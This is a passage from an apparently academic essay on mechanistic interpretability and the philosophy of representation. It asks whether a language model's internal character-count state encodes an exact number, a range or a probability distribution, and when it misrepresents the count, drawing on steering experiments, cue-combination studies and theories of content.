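A staircase with jumps halfway between whole numbers, whatever word came next, would be strong evidence that later layers treat the state as a whole number. A slope would be much weaker evidence, because a probability distribution and a range can produce nearly the same slope. If the state represents a normal distribution with a spread of 6, the probability of a break should be about 40% at 57 and 60% at 60. If it instead represents a range that extends six characters either side of its reading, later layers might use the share of the range that is too long for the word to fit as the probability of a break. At 57, five of the 13 counts from 51 to 63 are too long, which is 38%. At 60, eight of 13 are, which is 62%.

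An exact count could also produce the same slope. Training rewards a language model for giving accurate probabilities. If 40% of the lines that produced the state for 57 needed a break, later layers could learn to assign a break a 40% probability in response to that state. The state would still represent exactly 57, and the weights of the later layers would encode the uncertainty.

A slope can also result from averaging. If the response jumps at 57.8 for one prompt, 58.4 for another and 59.1 for a third, the average over many prompts will look smooth. The researcher therefore has to examine prompts one at a time.

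How the output changes as the shift grows is more informative than the smallest shift that has any effect, since even a tiny shift usually changes the output of a smooth network a little. Sarfati and colleagues do, however, mention earlier work on GPT-2 that found "activation plateaus", where small shifts hardly changed the output. If shifts of the same size in random directions also hardly change it, the plateau reflects a general tolerance of noise rather than a range of counts.

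Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the experiment most like this one in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the model's state from one answer to another in 50 steps, a kind of intervention usually called steering.

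Moving along the curve shifted probability steadily through neighbouring answers, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made it jump between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any weekday or age. The outputs also strayed less from those the model gives without intervention when the movement followed the curve. For ages, the score for this deviation was 5.21 along the curve and 13.49 along the straight line. Averaged over the four tasks, following the curve was 2.8 times better.

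These results are good evidence that the shape of the curve affects the model's output, but weaker evidence about what a point represents. On a path from age 36 to age 91, 50 steps are more than a year apart, too coarse to show what happens between 57 and 58. The weekday paths are much finer, but Wurgaft and colleagues report averages over 16 prompts, which could hide a jump in the results for each prompt. They also intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the state is largely about the answer the model is about to give rather than a quantity it has estimated from the text.

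Their method also relies on exact labels, since they sorted the activations by the correct answer before fitting the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) avoids this by training an encoder so that distances between the encoder's outputs match distances between activations, or between the model's output distributions. A curve found this way would be fairer to the range reading, because the researcher wouldn't have paired each point with an exact value in advance.

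### Moving a point off the curve

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues started from a series of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found lay fairly close to the curve (R² = 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line). For ages, the match was looser (0.47, compared with 0.24). Activations some distance from the curve may therefore produce much the same answers as activations on it, so they could also encode a second feature, such as confidence.

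To test for one, a researcher can keep the position at 57 and move the activation sideways:

h′ = x(57) + a × d,

where d is a direction perpendicular to the curve at that point and a is the size of the move. If the state represents only an exact value, or a range whose width depends only on position, the move should make no difference. If it represents a distribution whose width depends on distance from the curve, the model should become more or less cautious while its best estimate stays at 57.

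The model's caution should also follow a specific pattern. On a line of at most 66 characters, the probability that the next word fits depends on the word's length and the width of the distribution:

| Characters the next word needs | Fits if the count is at most | Probability of fitting, spread 3 | Probability of fitting, spread 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 93% | 77% |
| 8 | 58 | 69% | 60% |
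| 11 | 55 | 31% | 40% |
| 14 | 52 | 7% | 23% |

A wider distribution lowers the first two probabilities and raises the last two. If the move had changed the estimate instead, all four would have gone up or down together.

The table also helps test another explanation, that a shorter vector might give later layers a weaker signal, so they fall back on how often lines break in general. If the model continues the line 90% of the time overall, a weaker signal would raise the probability of continuing before an eight-character word, whereas a wider distribution would lower it.

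An exact count with a separate confidence signal could also make the model more cautious. But if all four probabilities matched a distribution with a single width, and the match held for other words and line widths, the state would be functioning as a probability distribution. Any remaining disagreement would mostly be about whether confidence is part of what the state represents.

If no sideways move produced this pattern, that would count against distributions whose width can vary independently of position, but not against those whose width depends only on position.

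A sideways move can also make the model malfunction. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car moving in a valley, then moved its activation in a straight line between two car positions. Partway along, the predicted frames showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, and the probability distribution over positions widened. However, they calculated that distribution from the distances between the activation and the average activation for each position, so an activation far from all the averages would get a wide distribution even if the network never used one. The blurred frames are better evidence that the network represents uncertainty, since its own decoder produced them, but the blur could be a malfunction.

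A safer choice is a sideways move that occurs naturally. The researcher could collect easy and hard lines that all have a reading of 57, subtract the average activation for the easy lines from the average for the hard ones, and add the difference to the activation for an easy line. If the model then treats the easy line as it normally treats hard ones, later layers use something in that difference, and the table could show whether it is a width.

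Sarfati and colleagues have separate curves for mean and spread, which are most of what this test requires. But all their interventions aimed to change the mean, so they don't show whether a push along the spread curve would widen the predictions without changing the mean. They also found that adding the two curves doesn't reproduce the surface the model uses for other combinations of mean and spread. A push that widens the predictions at a mean of 500 might therefore have a different effect at 300, so a researcher would have to map the whole surface first.

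Moving along one dimension of a surface without disturbing the other seems possible. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a language model word sequences produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid with a different word in each square. The model's states formed a two-dimensional surface. Moving along one direction changed the row with little effect on the column, and the reverse was true for the other direction.

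Research on brains suggests that response variability, as well as total activity, might carry a width. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* points out that variability in visual cortex is greatest without a stimulus and falls with higher contrast and with attention. If variability over time represents uncertainty, a point from a single moment can't. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, found another candidate in small artificial networks. In several tasks, more reliable inputs activated fewer hidden units but made those units respond more strongly. With a different readout, the uncertainty showed up in the average activity instead, so the right feature depends partly on what the later stages do.

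There is also evidence that human behaviour follows uncertainty in the visual system. Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, decoded probability distributions from brain scans and found that people's reported confidence tracked the shape of these distributions. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, let people choose which of two noisy visual stimuli to judge, and found that they reliably chose the less uncertain one. Both results are hard to explain if the brain keeps only a best estimate, but an estimate with a confidence signal would explain the choices, and perhaps the confidence reports too. The brain scan result is also only a correlation. Experiments that change a network's activation could show what causes the confidence.

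### Combining two estimates

Suppose a system has two independent estimates of the same length, 57 with a spread of 6 and 66 with a spread of 3. The best way to combine normally distributed estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread. The reliabilities here are 1/36 and 1/9, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

0.2 × 57 + 0.8 × 66 = 64.2.

The spread of the combined estimate is 1/√(1/36 + 1/9), or about 2.7, which is smaller than the spread of either estimate alone. A system that ignores reliability and takes the plain average gets 61.5, with a spread of about 3.4, which is worse than using the second estimate alone.

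An answer of 64.2 would count against the view that each state represents only an exact value, since the two values alone give no reason to favour either. The system might still have learned that one source is usually better, so the experimenter should vary each source's reliability unpredictably from trial to trial. An exact value with a confidence signal could also produce 64.2 if the signal was detailed enough to set the weights.

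Ranges can give nearly the same result. If each range extends two spreads either side of its center, the first runs from 45 to 69 and the second from 60 to 72. They overlap from 60 to 69, and the middle of the overlap is 64.5, which few experiments could distinguish from 64.2.

Bringing the estimates closer together would separate these readings. Suppose the second estimate is 60, so its range is 54 to 66. If the first estimate is anywhere from 54 to 66, its wider range contains all of the second one, and the middle of the overlap stays at 60. With distributions, moving the first estimate from 54 to 66 would move the answer from 58.8 to 61.2. A flat response would therefore count against distributions, and a steady slope would count against sharp ranges. (Vague ranges might produce a slope too, depending on how their edges combine.)

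A system can also fail this test because it represents the wrong width. If it treated the first estimate as having a spread of 3 instead of 6, the weights would be equal and the answer would be 61.5, as if it had ignored reliability. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* suggests that people make this kind of mistake. A single answer of 61.5 is therefore inconclusive, and the experimenter has to change the reliability and see whether the weights change.

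It isn't obvious how to run this experiment on the character count, because the experiment needs two separate estimates that conflict, and Gurnee and colleagues describe a single count that successive layers refine. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the model's counting, which might be a way to shift an estimate. Models that accept both text and images are easier to test.

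In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) ran such a test on nine models. The models estimated the position of a marker, the ratio of two lines and the distance between the ends of a maze path, using text, an image or both. Ma and colleagues compared the answers to prompts containing both text and an image with the average that reliability weighting would give. They cite Ernst and Banks (2002), who reported that people combine sight and touch in this statistically optimal way.

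When Ma and colleagues blurred the images in the line task, many of the models relied on them less. GPT-5 Mini weighted its inputs less well on the maze task. Its error, relative to always guessing the middle of the range, was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If these errors reflect the spreads, the image should have received about 1/400 of the weight of the text, but it still affected the answers. Llama-4 Maverick did better than a reliability-weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers, perhaps because a model given both inputs can use information that neither answer contains.

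Ma and colleagues also tested whether the models relied more on prior information when this was warranted, such as when an image was blurred. GPT-5 Mini got the highest possible score for this on two of the three tasks, although the score also counts it as a success when a model's reliance on prior information doesn't change. If GPT-5 Mini does adjust for uncertainty in one way but not another, that would fit separate learned responses better than a single represented distribution that every later stage can use.

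The study measured only behaviour, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Blur is visible in the image, so a model could learn to rely less on blurred images without representing a width for each estimate. GPT-5 Mini's reasoning couldn't be switched off completely, so some of its answers may reflect explicit calculation. To connect the results to points on a manifold, a researcher would have to find the internal states that represent the two estimates, change the apparent width of one, and see whether the model then weighted the two estimates differently.

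Orhan and Ma looked inside the networks they trained. These networks received noisy signals from simulated neurons, and the reliability of each signal varied from trial to trial. The feedback gave only the correct answer, never a probability. The networks still performed nearly as well as possible on tasks that included combining two cues, and much better than a model that weighted the cues equally.

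In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a network on only 50 examples, in which both cues were equally weak or equally strong. They then tested it with one cue up to five times as strong as the other. The network gave the stronger cue more weight, by about the right amount, and its error was 10.9% above the minimum. It couldn't have memorised these weights, because its training included no cues of unequal strength. But a network that adds up the activity from both cues automatically gives the stronger one more weight, so the result doesn't require a separate representation of width.

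Orhan and Ma tested whether the hidden layer kept the width by freezing the layer and connecting it to a new network that also received a third cue. The new network could combine all three cues well only if the frozen layer carried information about how reliable the first two were. Its performance was close to the best possible, which shows that the width was available. But by the use principle this is weaker evidence about the original network, because Orhan and Ma trained new connections to use the width, much as a researcher trains a probe.

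Another of their tasks is more convincing because the width affected the network's own next step, without an added readout. The network had to track a changing quantity by combining each new signal with its previous estimate. To weight the two correctly, it had to carry forward how uncertain the previous estimate was.

### When errors have unequal costs

A system that represents a distribution can also adjust its answers when some errors matter more than others. Suppose the true count follows a normal distribution with a mean of 57 and a spread of 6, and each character of underestimation costs three times as much as each character of overestimation. Raising the answer by one character costs 1 if the true count is lower and saves 3 if it is higher. The answer should therefore rise until a lower count is three times as likely as a higher one. That happens at the value with 75% of the distribution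 below it:

57 + 0.674 × 6 ≈ 61.

An exact value of 57 gives a system no reason to answer 61. But the system could still answer 61, without representing uncertainty, if it learned to add four to every estimate. That correction would work well in training if the spread and the penalties for errors never changed.

The control is to train the system on some combinations of spread and cost, then test it on others:

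| Cost of underestimating relative to overestimating | Distribution, spread 6 | Distribution, spread 3 | Range of 49 to 65 | Exact value plus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61 |
| 9 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 61 |
| 99 | 71.0 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 61 |

The figures for the range assume that the system treats every value in it as equally likely. When underestimates are penalized three times as heavily as overestimates, the range, the wider distribution and the constant correction all give 61, so an experiment with only that condition couldn't distinguish them. At 99 to 1, their answers differ widely. A system that represents a range of 49 to 65 has no reason to answer more than 65, however large the penalty for underestimating, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit.

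The correction might also be proportional. If the spread is always about 10% of the count and the cost ratio is 3, adding 7% to every estimate gives nearly the right answer. The test therefore needs lines with the same reading but different spreads. A system that uses the spread should answer about 61 for the harder lines and 59 for the easier ones, while a system that has learned to add a fixed percentage would give the same answer for both.

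Someone could run a rough version by stating the penalties for errors in a language model's prompt. But the model might have learned from its training data to add a margin when underestimates are penalized more heavily, and might choose the margin without using its count state. It would be better to fine-tune a small model with unequal penalties, test it on new combinations of spread and penalty, and then move its activations sideways to see whether the margin changes. Ma and colleagues told some models that their observations were noisy, but neither they, Wurgaft and colleagues, nor Sarfati and colleagues penalized errors in one direction more heavily. Their results therefore leave open whether a language model would use the width of a represented distribution to choose its margin.

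## When does an imprecise point misrepresent a quantity?

In the running example, the line has 60 characters, the model's state gives a reading of 57, and readings for such lines have a spread of 6. Whether the state misrepresents the line depends on what it represents:

| What the state represents | A line of 60 | A line of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 57 | Wrong by 3 | Wrong by 23 |
| 51 to 63 | Correct | Wrong |
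| About 57 | Correct, or borderline if "about" is strict | Wrong |
| A normal distribution with mean 57 and spread 6 | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

The first row still applies when a confidence signal is added. Someone who says "57, but I'm not sure" about a line of 60 is right to be unsure, but 57 is still wrong.

No single line can make the distribution false, because even 80 is one of the possibilities it allows for. The distribution could count as correct if it matches the true chances, but these must be relative to less than the whole text of the line. The whole text determines the number of characters, so the chance that this line has 60 would be 100%, and any distribution with a spread would be wrong. The chances could be, for example, the frequencies of different counts among all the lines that produce this state.

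### Scoring a distribution

Although one line can't show that a distribution is right or wrong, we can score the distribution on it. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the distribution gives to the true value. For a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, the score on a line of n characters is

ln p(n) = −ln s − ½ ln(2π) − (n − m)² / (2s²).

Higher scores are better. The first term penalises wide distributions, and the last penalises distributions that are far from the truth for their width. The table gives the scores of four distributions on the line of 60, and their average scores over many lines if the errors really have a spread of 6:

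| Spread of the distribution | Score at 60, with mean 57 | Average score over many lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.42 | −18.92 |
| 3 | −2.52 | −4.02 |
| 6 | −2.84 | −3.21 |
| 20 | −3.93 | −3.96 |

The distribution with a spread of 1 scores badly because 60 is three standard deviations from its mean. A uniform distribution over counts from 1 to 150, whatever the line, would score higher, at −ln 150, or −5.01. The distribution with a spread of 20 has 60 well within its range, but it puts too much probability on counts that are much too high or low.

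On this line, a spread of 3 scores best of the four because the error happened to be 3. Over many lines, a spread of 6 scores best. The score on a single line depends partly on luck, but the average score is always highest when the distribution matches the actual frequencies.

Calibration can't be judged from a single line either. States are calibrated if the probabilities they represent match how often things turn out that way. A normal distribution with mean 57 and standard deviation 6 puts half its probability between about 53 and 61, so if the state is calibrated, about half of the lines that produce it should have counts in that interval. The line of 60 does, but it would also fall in the middle half of a distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20. A line outside the interval wouldn't show poor calibration, since about half of the lines should be outside it. With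 100 lines, we would expect about 50 inside, give or take 5, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 50% from 70% but not from 55%.

Calibration also depends on which lines we include. In an earlier example, readings for 60-character lines averaged 57 for prose and 63 for computer code, each with a spread of 2. The true count is above the reading half the time for an equal mixture of the two, as it should be, but 93% of the time for prose alone.

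A perfectly calibrated state can still be uninformative. If all 150 counts are equally common, a model that always gives each count a probability of 1/150 is perfectly calibrated.

### Ranges that are never wrong

A state that represents "1 to 150 characters" is correct about every line in the experiment but useless for deciding where to break a line.

One remedy is to penalise width as well as misses. Suppose a range receives one penalty point for each character of width and six for each character by which the true count falls outside it. For the line of 60 characters, the range 51–63 receives 12 points and the range 1–150 receives 149. The range 56–58 receives 14, which is 2 for its width and 12 for missing by two characters.

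If the errors have a spread of 6, the range with the lowest average penalty extends about 6 characters either side of the reading. If the penalty were 40 points for each character of a miss, that range would extend about 12. The rule gives the most useful range for a given set of penalties, but it doesn't settle where the edges of the represented range are, because a state could represent a range that is too narrow or too wide for those penalties.

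### Bias and random error

The five lines of 60 characters in an earlier example gave readings of 57, 60, 62, 59 and 61. Their average is 59.8, so the errors mostly cancel out. Suppose another model gives 57, 57, 58, 56 and 57 for the same lines. Its readings are more consistent, but they are too low by 3 on average. Bias is the average error, and random error is the variation around that average. The two add up to the mean squared error:

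mean squared error = bias² + variance.

For the first model, this is 0.04 + 2.96 = 3.0. For the second, it is 9 + 0.4 = 9.4.

If the states represent exact values, the first model is right about one of the five lines and the second is never right. If they represent ranges of six characters either side, both models are right about all five lines, and the second model's bias is hidden. If they represent distributions, a suitable width can allow for random error but not properly for bias, because the true counts will keep falling on the same side of the mean.

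Human number perception has both kinds of error. Clarke and Beck describe an experiment in which Burr and Ross had adults stare at a display of dots for 30 seconds. Those who had stared at many dots then underestimated the number in the next display, while those who had stared at few overestimated it. In other experiments, people's estimates depended on the area the dots covered.

Clarke and Beck point out that such influences could affect how the brain first encodes the dots or how it later chooses a response. If they affect only the choice of response, the brain may represent the number well and still produce a biased answer. Burr and Ross's participants reported that the displays looked more or less numerous, which suggests at least this bias arises earlier.

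Bias isn't always a fault. In the earlier example of a text whose lines average 40 characters, the best estimate for a reading of 57 was about 51. A readout that gives such estimates is biased for long lines, but no readout has a smaller average squared error over the whole text. Clarke and Beck suggest that people may likewise use the area of a display to compensate for the imprecision of their number sense.

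### Compressed scales and the choice of readout

A readout can undo the compression of the logarithmic curve described earlier, so the compression isn't an error. A count of 60 has position 20 × ln(60), or 81.9, and e^(81.9/20) is 60. If a researcher assumed that the counts from 1 to 150 were evenly spaced along the curve, they would read the same position as about 123. That mistake would be the researcher's, unless the network's later layers decoded the position in the same way.

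A readout can also hide an error. Suppose a network undercounts every line by three characters, so its later layers treat lines of 60 characters as lines of 57 and break them too late. A researcher trains a probe on these activations, labeling each one with the true count. The probe learns to output 60 for the state that the network uses as 57, which hides the error. The averages that define the manifold hide it too, because the researcher also calculates them using true counts. On text like their training text, these methods can therefore reveal random error but not a constant bias. To find the bias, the researcher has to look at how the network uses the state, such as where it breaks lines.

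Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from vision in *Use and usability*. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image may at first reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their visual states carry as much information about its location as anyone else's, so an outside decoder could recover it perfectly. Baker and colleagues conclude that if we treat any state that carries information as a representation, we have no principle for identifying misrepresentation.

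### Why doesn't the state mean "57 or 60"?

If lines of 60 often produce the state that gives a reading of 57, the state may represent "57 or 60" and be correct in both cases. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Jerry Fodor's version, in which a horse in poor light sometimes causes a state that dogs usually cause. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent "dog or horse" and could never be wrong.

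The problem is worse for magnitudes because the supposedly wrong causes are so common. If all counts are equally frequent and the spread is 6, lines of 60 characters produce a reading of 57 almost as often as lines of 57 do, and only about one in fifteen of the lines that produce that reading has exactly 57 characters. If lines of 60 were 14% more common than lines of 57, they would produce the reading more often. The disjunction would also include almost every other count, since almost any count could occasionally produce the reading.

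#### Information

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, tried to explain representation in terms of information. On his strict definition, a signal carries the information that a line has 57 characters only if it makes this certain, so no noisy state can carry that information. To explain error, Dretske distinguished a learning period from later use. The state acquires its content during learning, when only the right things cause it, and other things can cause it by mistake later. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that the difficulty for Dretske's account lies in this distinction.

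The learning period is especially unhelpful for a neural network. Lines of 60 produced the state throughout training, so there was never a time when only lines of 57 did. A looser definition, on which a state carries information about any count whose probability it changes, doesn't help either, because the state would then carry information about 57, 60 and nearly every other count.

#### Asymmetric dependence

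Fodor's answer was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. The horse triggers the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, horses would stop too. In better light, horses would stop triggering it but dogs would continue to.

For the count, the connection with 60 doesn't seem to depend on the connection with 57. Removing the noise would fit the same pattern as before, since lines of 60 would no longer give a reading of 57, but lines of 57 still would. But if we shift the curve slightly, so that the state lies where lines of 58 fall on average, lines of 57 will produce the state slightly less often, while lines of 60 will produce it more often (about 6.3% of the time instead of 5.9%).

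It is also unclear what removing the noise would mean. A language model's noise comes mostly from context, so removing it would require changing how the model counts, and there are many ways to do that. If the model consistently undercounts prose by three characters, removing only the random error would leave a reading of exactly 57 for 60-character lines of prose. Asymmetric dependence would then favour 60 for prose.

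#### Function

Other theories explain a state's content by what the state is for. Ruth Millikan emphasises the processes that use the state, and Karen Neander emphasises what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that, on evolutionary theories of this kind, content depends on how the state supports its function under the normal conditions in which that function evolved.

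Poor light is arguably not a normal condition for recognising dogs, but long words and unusual topics are normal in the text that language models train on. The normal conditions for counting characters therefore include most of the noise. The success of later layers doesn't single out 57 as the represented value either, because any nearby count leads to the right decision when a line has plenty of room.

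Neander's emphasis on the system that produces the representation seems more promising. Training adjusted the whole counting mechanism, so its function is presumably to make position on the curve vary with the number of characters. Each point could then get its content from this general rule, as each height of the mercury in a thermometer does. This would explain why the state is about characters rather than tokens, and why a point that never occurred in training could still represent something. But the rule might pair each position with an exact count or with a range around that count, and training would reward both equally.

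An account of function can also rely too heavily on history. A network could, by chance, have exactly the same weights as a trained one. If content came only from past selection, this network's states couldn't misrepresent anything, even though it would break lines in the same wrong places as the trained one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises this kind of case as a problem for purely evolutionary theories. It adds, drawing on Nick Shea's work, that such a system could acquire contents once it began to learn from feedback.

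Shea also links content to explanation, writing that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior" (quoted in Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*). Suppose a line can hold 66 characters and already has 60, and the model adds a word that needs eight. If the state represented exactly 57, misrepresentation explains the mistake, because the word would then have fit. If it represented 51 to 63, the representation was correct, so misrepresentation can't explain the mistake. This gives the exact-value reading some advantage.

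The advantage is small, though, because behaviour can fail for other reasons. In Yetman's example, someone holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round. They reliably go astray, but it is still a map of Toronto. Similarly, a well-calibrated distribution might give the word a 60% chance of fitting. A model that acted on such odds would often make mistakes without misrepresenting anything.

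#### The right level of detail

Clarke and Beck would like a theory of content to support their claim that the approximate number system represents numbers rather than "numerosities". But they think the leading theories, including Shea's and Neander's, have the wrong granularity for this. These theories also seem to have the wrong granularity for deciding whether a point represents exactly 57 or the range 51 to 63, since that distinction is even finer.

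Without such a theory, Clarke and Beck prefer contents that other sciences already recognise. They agree with Tyler Burge that a frog's visual system represents flies rather than undetached fly parts, because biologists explain the frog's needs in terms of flies. This is a good reason to reject "57 or 60", since leaving out 58 and 59 wouldn't help explain anything. But it isn't a reason to reject "51 to 63", since ranges are no stranger than exact numbers.

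In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about neural networks in general. They imagine a network that almost perfectly follows a simple procedure, which includes checking whether two things are the same. For one pair of different things, the network enters the state that normally means "same" and gives the wrong answer. We can say that it misrepresents this pair, or we can describe a more complicated procedure that makes an exception for the pair, which the network follows without error. Misrepresentation therefore seems to depend on preferring some descriptions of the network to others that fit it better.

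They suggest two reasons for such a preference. A simpler description may predict more, and the larger system may treat the deviation as an error and tend to correct it. Both reasons support saying that the line-breaking model counts characters and sometimes gets the count wrong. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that five attention heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and that eleven heads in the first two layers together reach 0.97. Later heads bring the estimate closer to the true count, which suggests that the earlier deviations are errors. But neither reason shows how close to the true count an estimate must be to no longer be an error.

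### Characters that disturb the count

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to make Claude 3.5 Haiku break lines wrongly. They used a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line, whose last line ended after 42 characters with "also called". The next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line, and it gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

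They then inserted @@ into the passage without changing the line's length. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, @@ marks a place where it can make sense to start counting. Some attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. After the insertion, these heads also attended to the @@, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

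Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any odd pair of characters would do this by trying 180 pairs in the same position, half of which were a single character repeated. Most pairs changed the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs, including @@, >> and }}, had a large effect, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that disrupted the counting heads more also tended to change the prediction more.

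The @@ also misled the model when it compared lengths directly, whichever order the options came in. But if the text after the @@ was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as the shorter one, which suggests that it was measuring from the @@.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the effect may occur because the model misapplies something it learned about cues such as @@. They cautiously compare it to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. They measured the probability of a line break and the pattern of attention, but didn't report what count a probe would read from the disturbed state, so at least three explanations are possible.

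The state might misrepresent the number of characters since the last line break. If the @@ ended 20 characters into the 42-character line and the state counted from there, a probe would give about 22, and the model would wrongly treat "aluminum" as short enough to fit. Replacing the state with the usual one for 42 should restore the line break.

The state might instead have changed what it represents, and correctly represent the 22 characters since the @@. The probe's reading and the effect of replacing the state would be the same in either case. The value 22 is wrong if training gave the state the function of tracking characters since the last line break, but right if that function is to track characters since the last line break or @@. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to where the count starts instead of how large it is.

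Or the count might still be 42, and a later step might have failed. The probe would then read 42, and replacing the state with the usual one for 42 would make little difference. This is less likely because the distracted heads are involved in counting, but it's still possible. The model also stores the line width at line breaks, so the distraction could have affected its width estimate. But if the model measured the width from the @@, the estimate would be too small, which should make a line break more likely, not less.

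If a probe did read about 22, the point would be best described as misrepresenting the count. The model compares its count with a line width measured from one line break to the next, so the comparison works only if the count also starts at a line break. A count from the @@ is useful in a git diff, but in ordinary prose it is the wrong number for the model's decision.

### What a claim of misrepresentation has to specify

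Geiger and colleagues take three criteria for saying that a state represents a property from earlier work by Harding. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same criteria, and counts the first as met if the activations carry enough information for a probe to succeed.

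Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman doesn't make the possibility of misrepresentation a separate condition.

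These criteria help establish that a state represents the character count. To decide whether a reading of 57 misrepresents a 60-character line, a researcher also has to specify the target quantity, the readout, the tolerance and the use.

The target quantity has to be defined exactly enough that there is a right answer. Gurnee and colleagues count all the characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. Leaving out a current token of four characters would change the right answer by four, which is more than the error in the running example. Gurnee and colleagues also mention that a model could in principle track printed width instead of characters if the original text used letters of different widths. Their first probes made little progress, and in hindsight they think they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of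 the position in the line and the line width. The shape of the curve isn't enough to identify the target either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can have similar representational geometries without being sensitive to the same property.

The researcher should also say what kind of readout produced the reading and what text it was fitted to. Without limits on the readout, almost any claim can come out true. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues which assumes, among other things, that the network is large enough. It shows that, with a complicated enough mapping, a network that solves a task can be described as implementing any algorithm for it. A readout should therefore be about as simple as what later layers could compute. The researcher should also know how often the readout is wrong on ordinary lines. The probes for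 Claude 3.5 Haiku were typically off by 5 characters, so a single reading of 57 on a line of 60 characters is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

The tolerance is how far the reading can be from the true value before the state counts as wrong. A reading of 57 for a 60-character line misrepresents its length if the tolerance is two characters, but not if it is five. The researcher should choose the tolerance before looking at the errors and give a reason for it. If the state represents a distribution, the researcher instead needs a scoring rule and a baseline score, such as the −5.01 of a model with no information about the line's length.

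Finally, the researcher has to show that the network uses the state as the claim requires. One test is to correct the state with the kind of swap described earlier and see whether the output improves. If the model wrongly continues a line of 60 but breaks it after the swap, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the state's position caused the mistake. This doesn't show that the state was false, because moving a range from 51–63 to 54–66 could have the same effect even though both ranges include 60.

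In a hypothetical case that meets all four requirements, the state after layer 1 has the function of tracking the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token, on prose with at most 66 characters per line. A linear readout fitted to other prose gives 57 when the true count is 60. This three-character error counts as misrepresentation because errors of more than two characters often change whether the next word fits. Correcting the state to 60 makes the model break the line. Someone who thought that only errors of more than five characters mattered could accept all these measurements and still deny that the state misrepresents the count.
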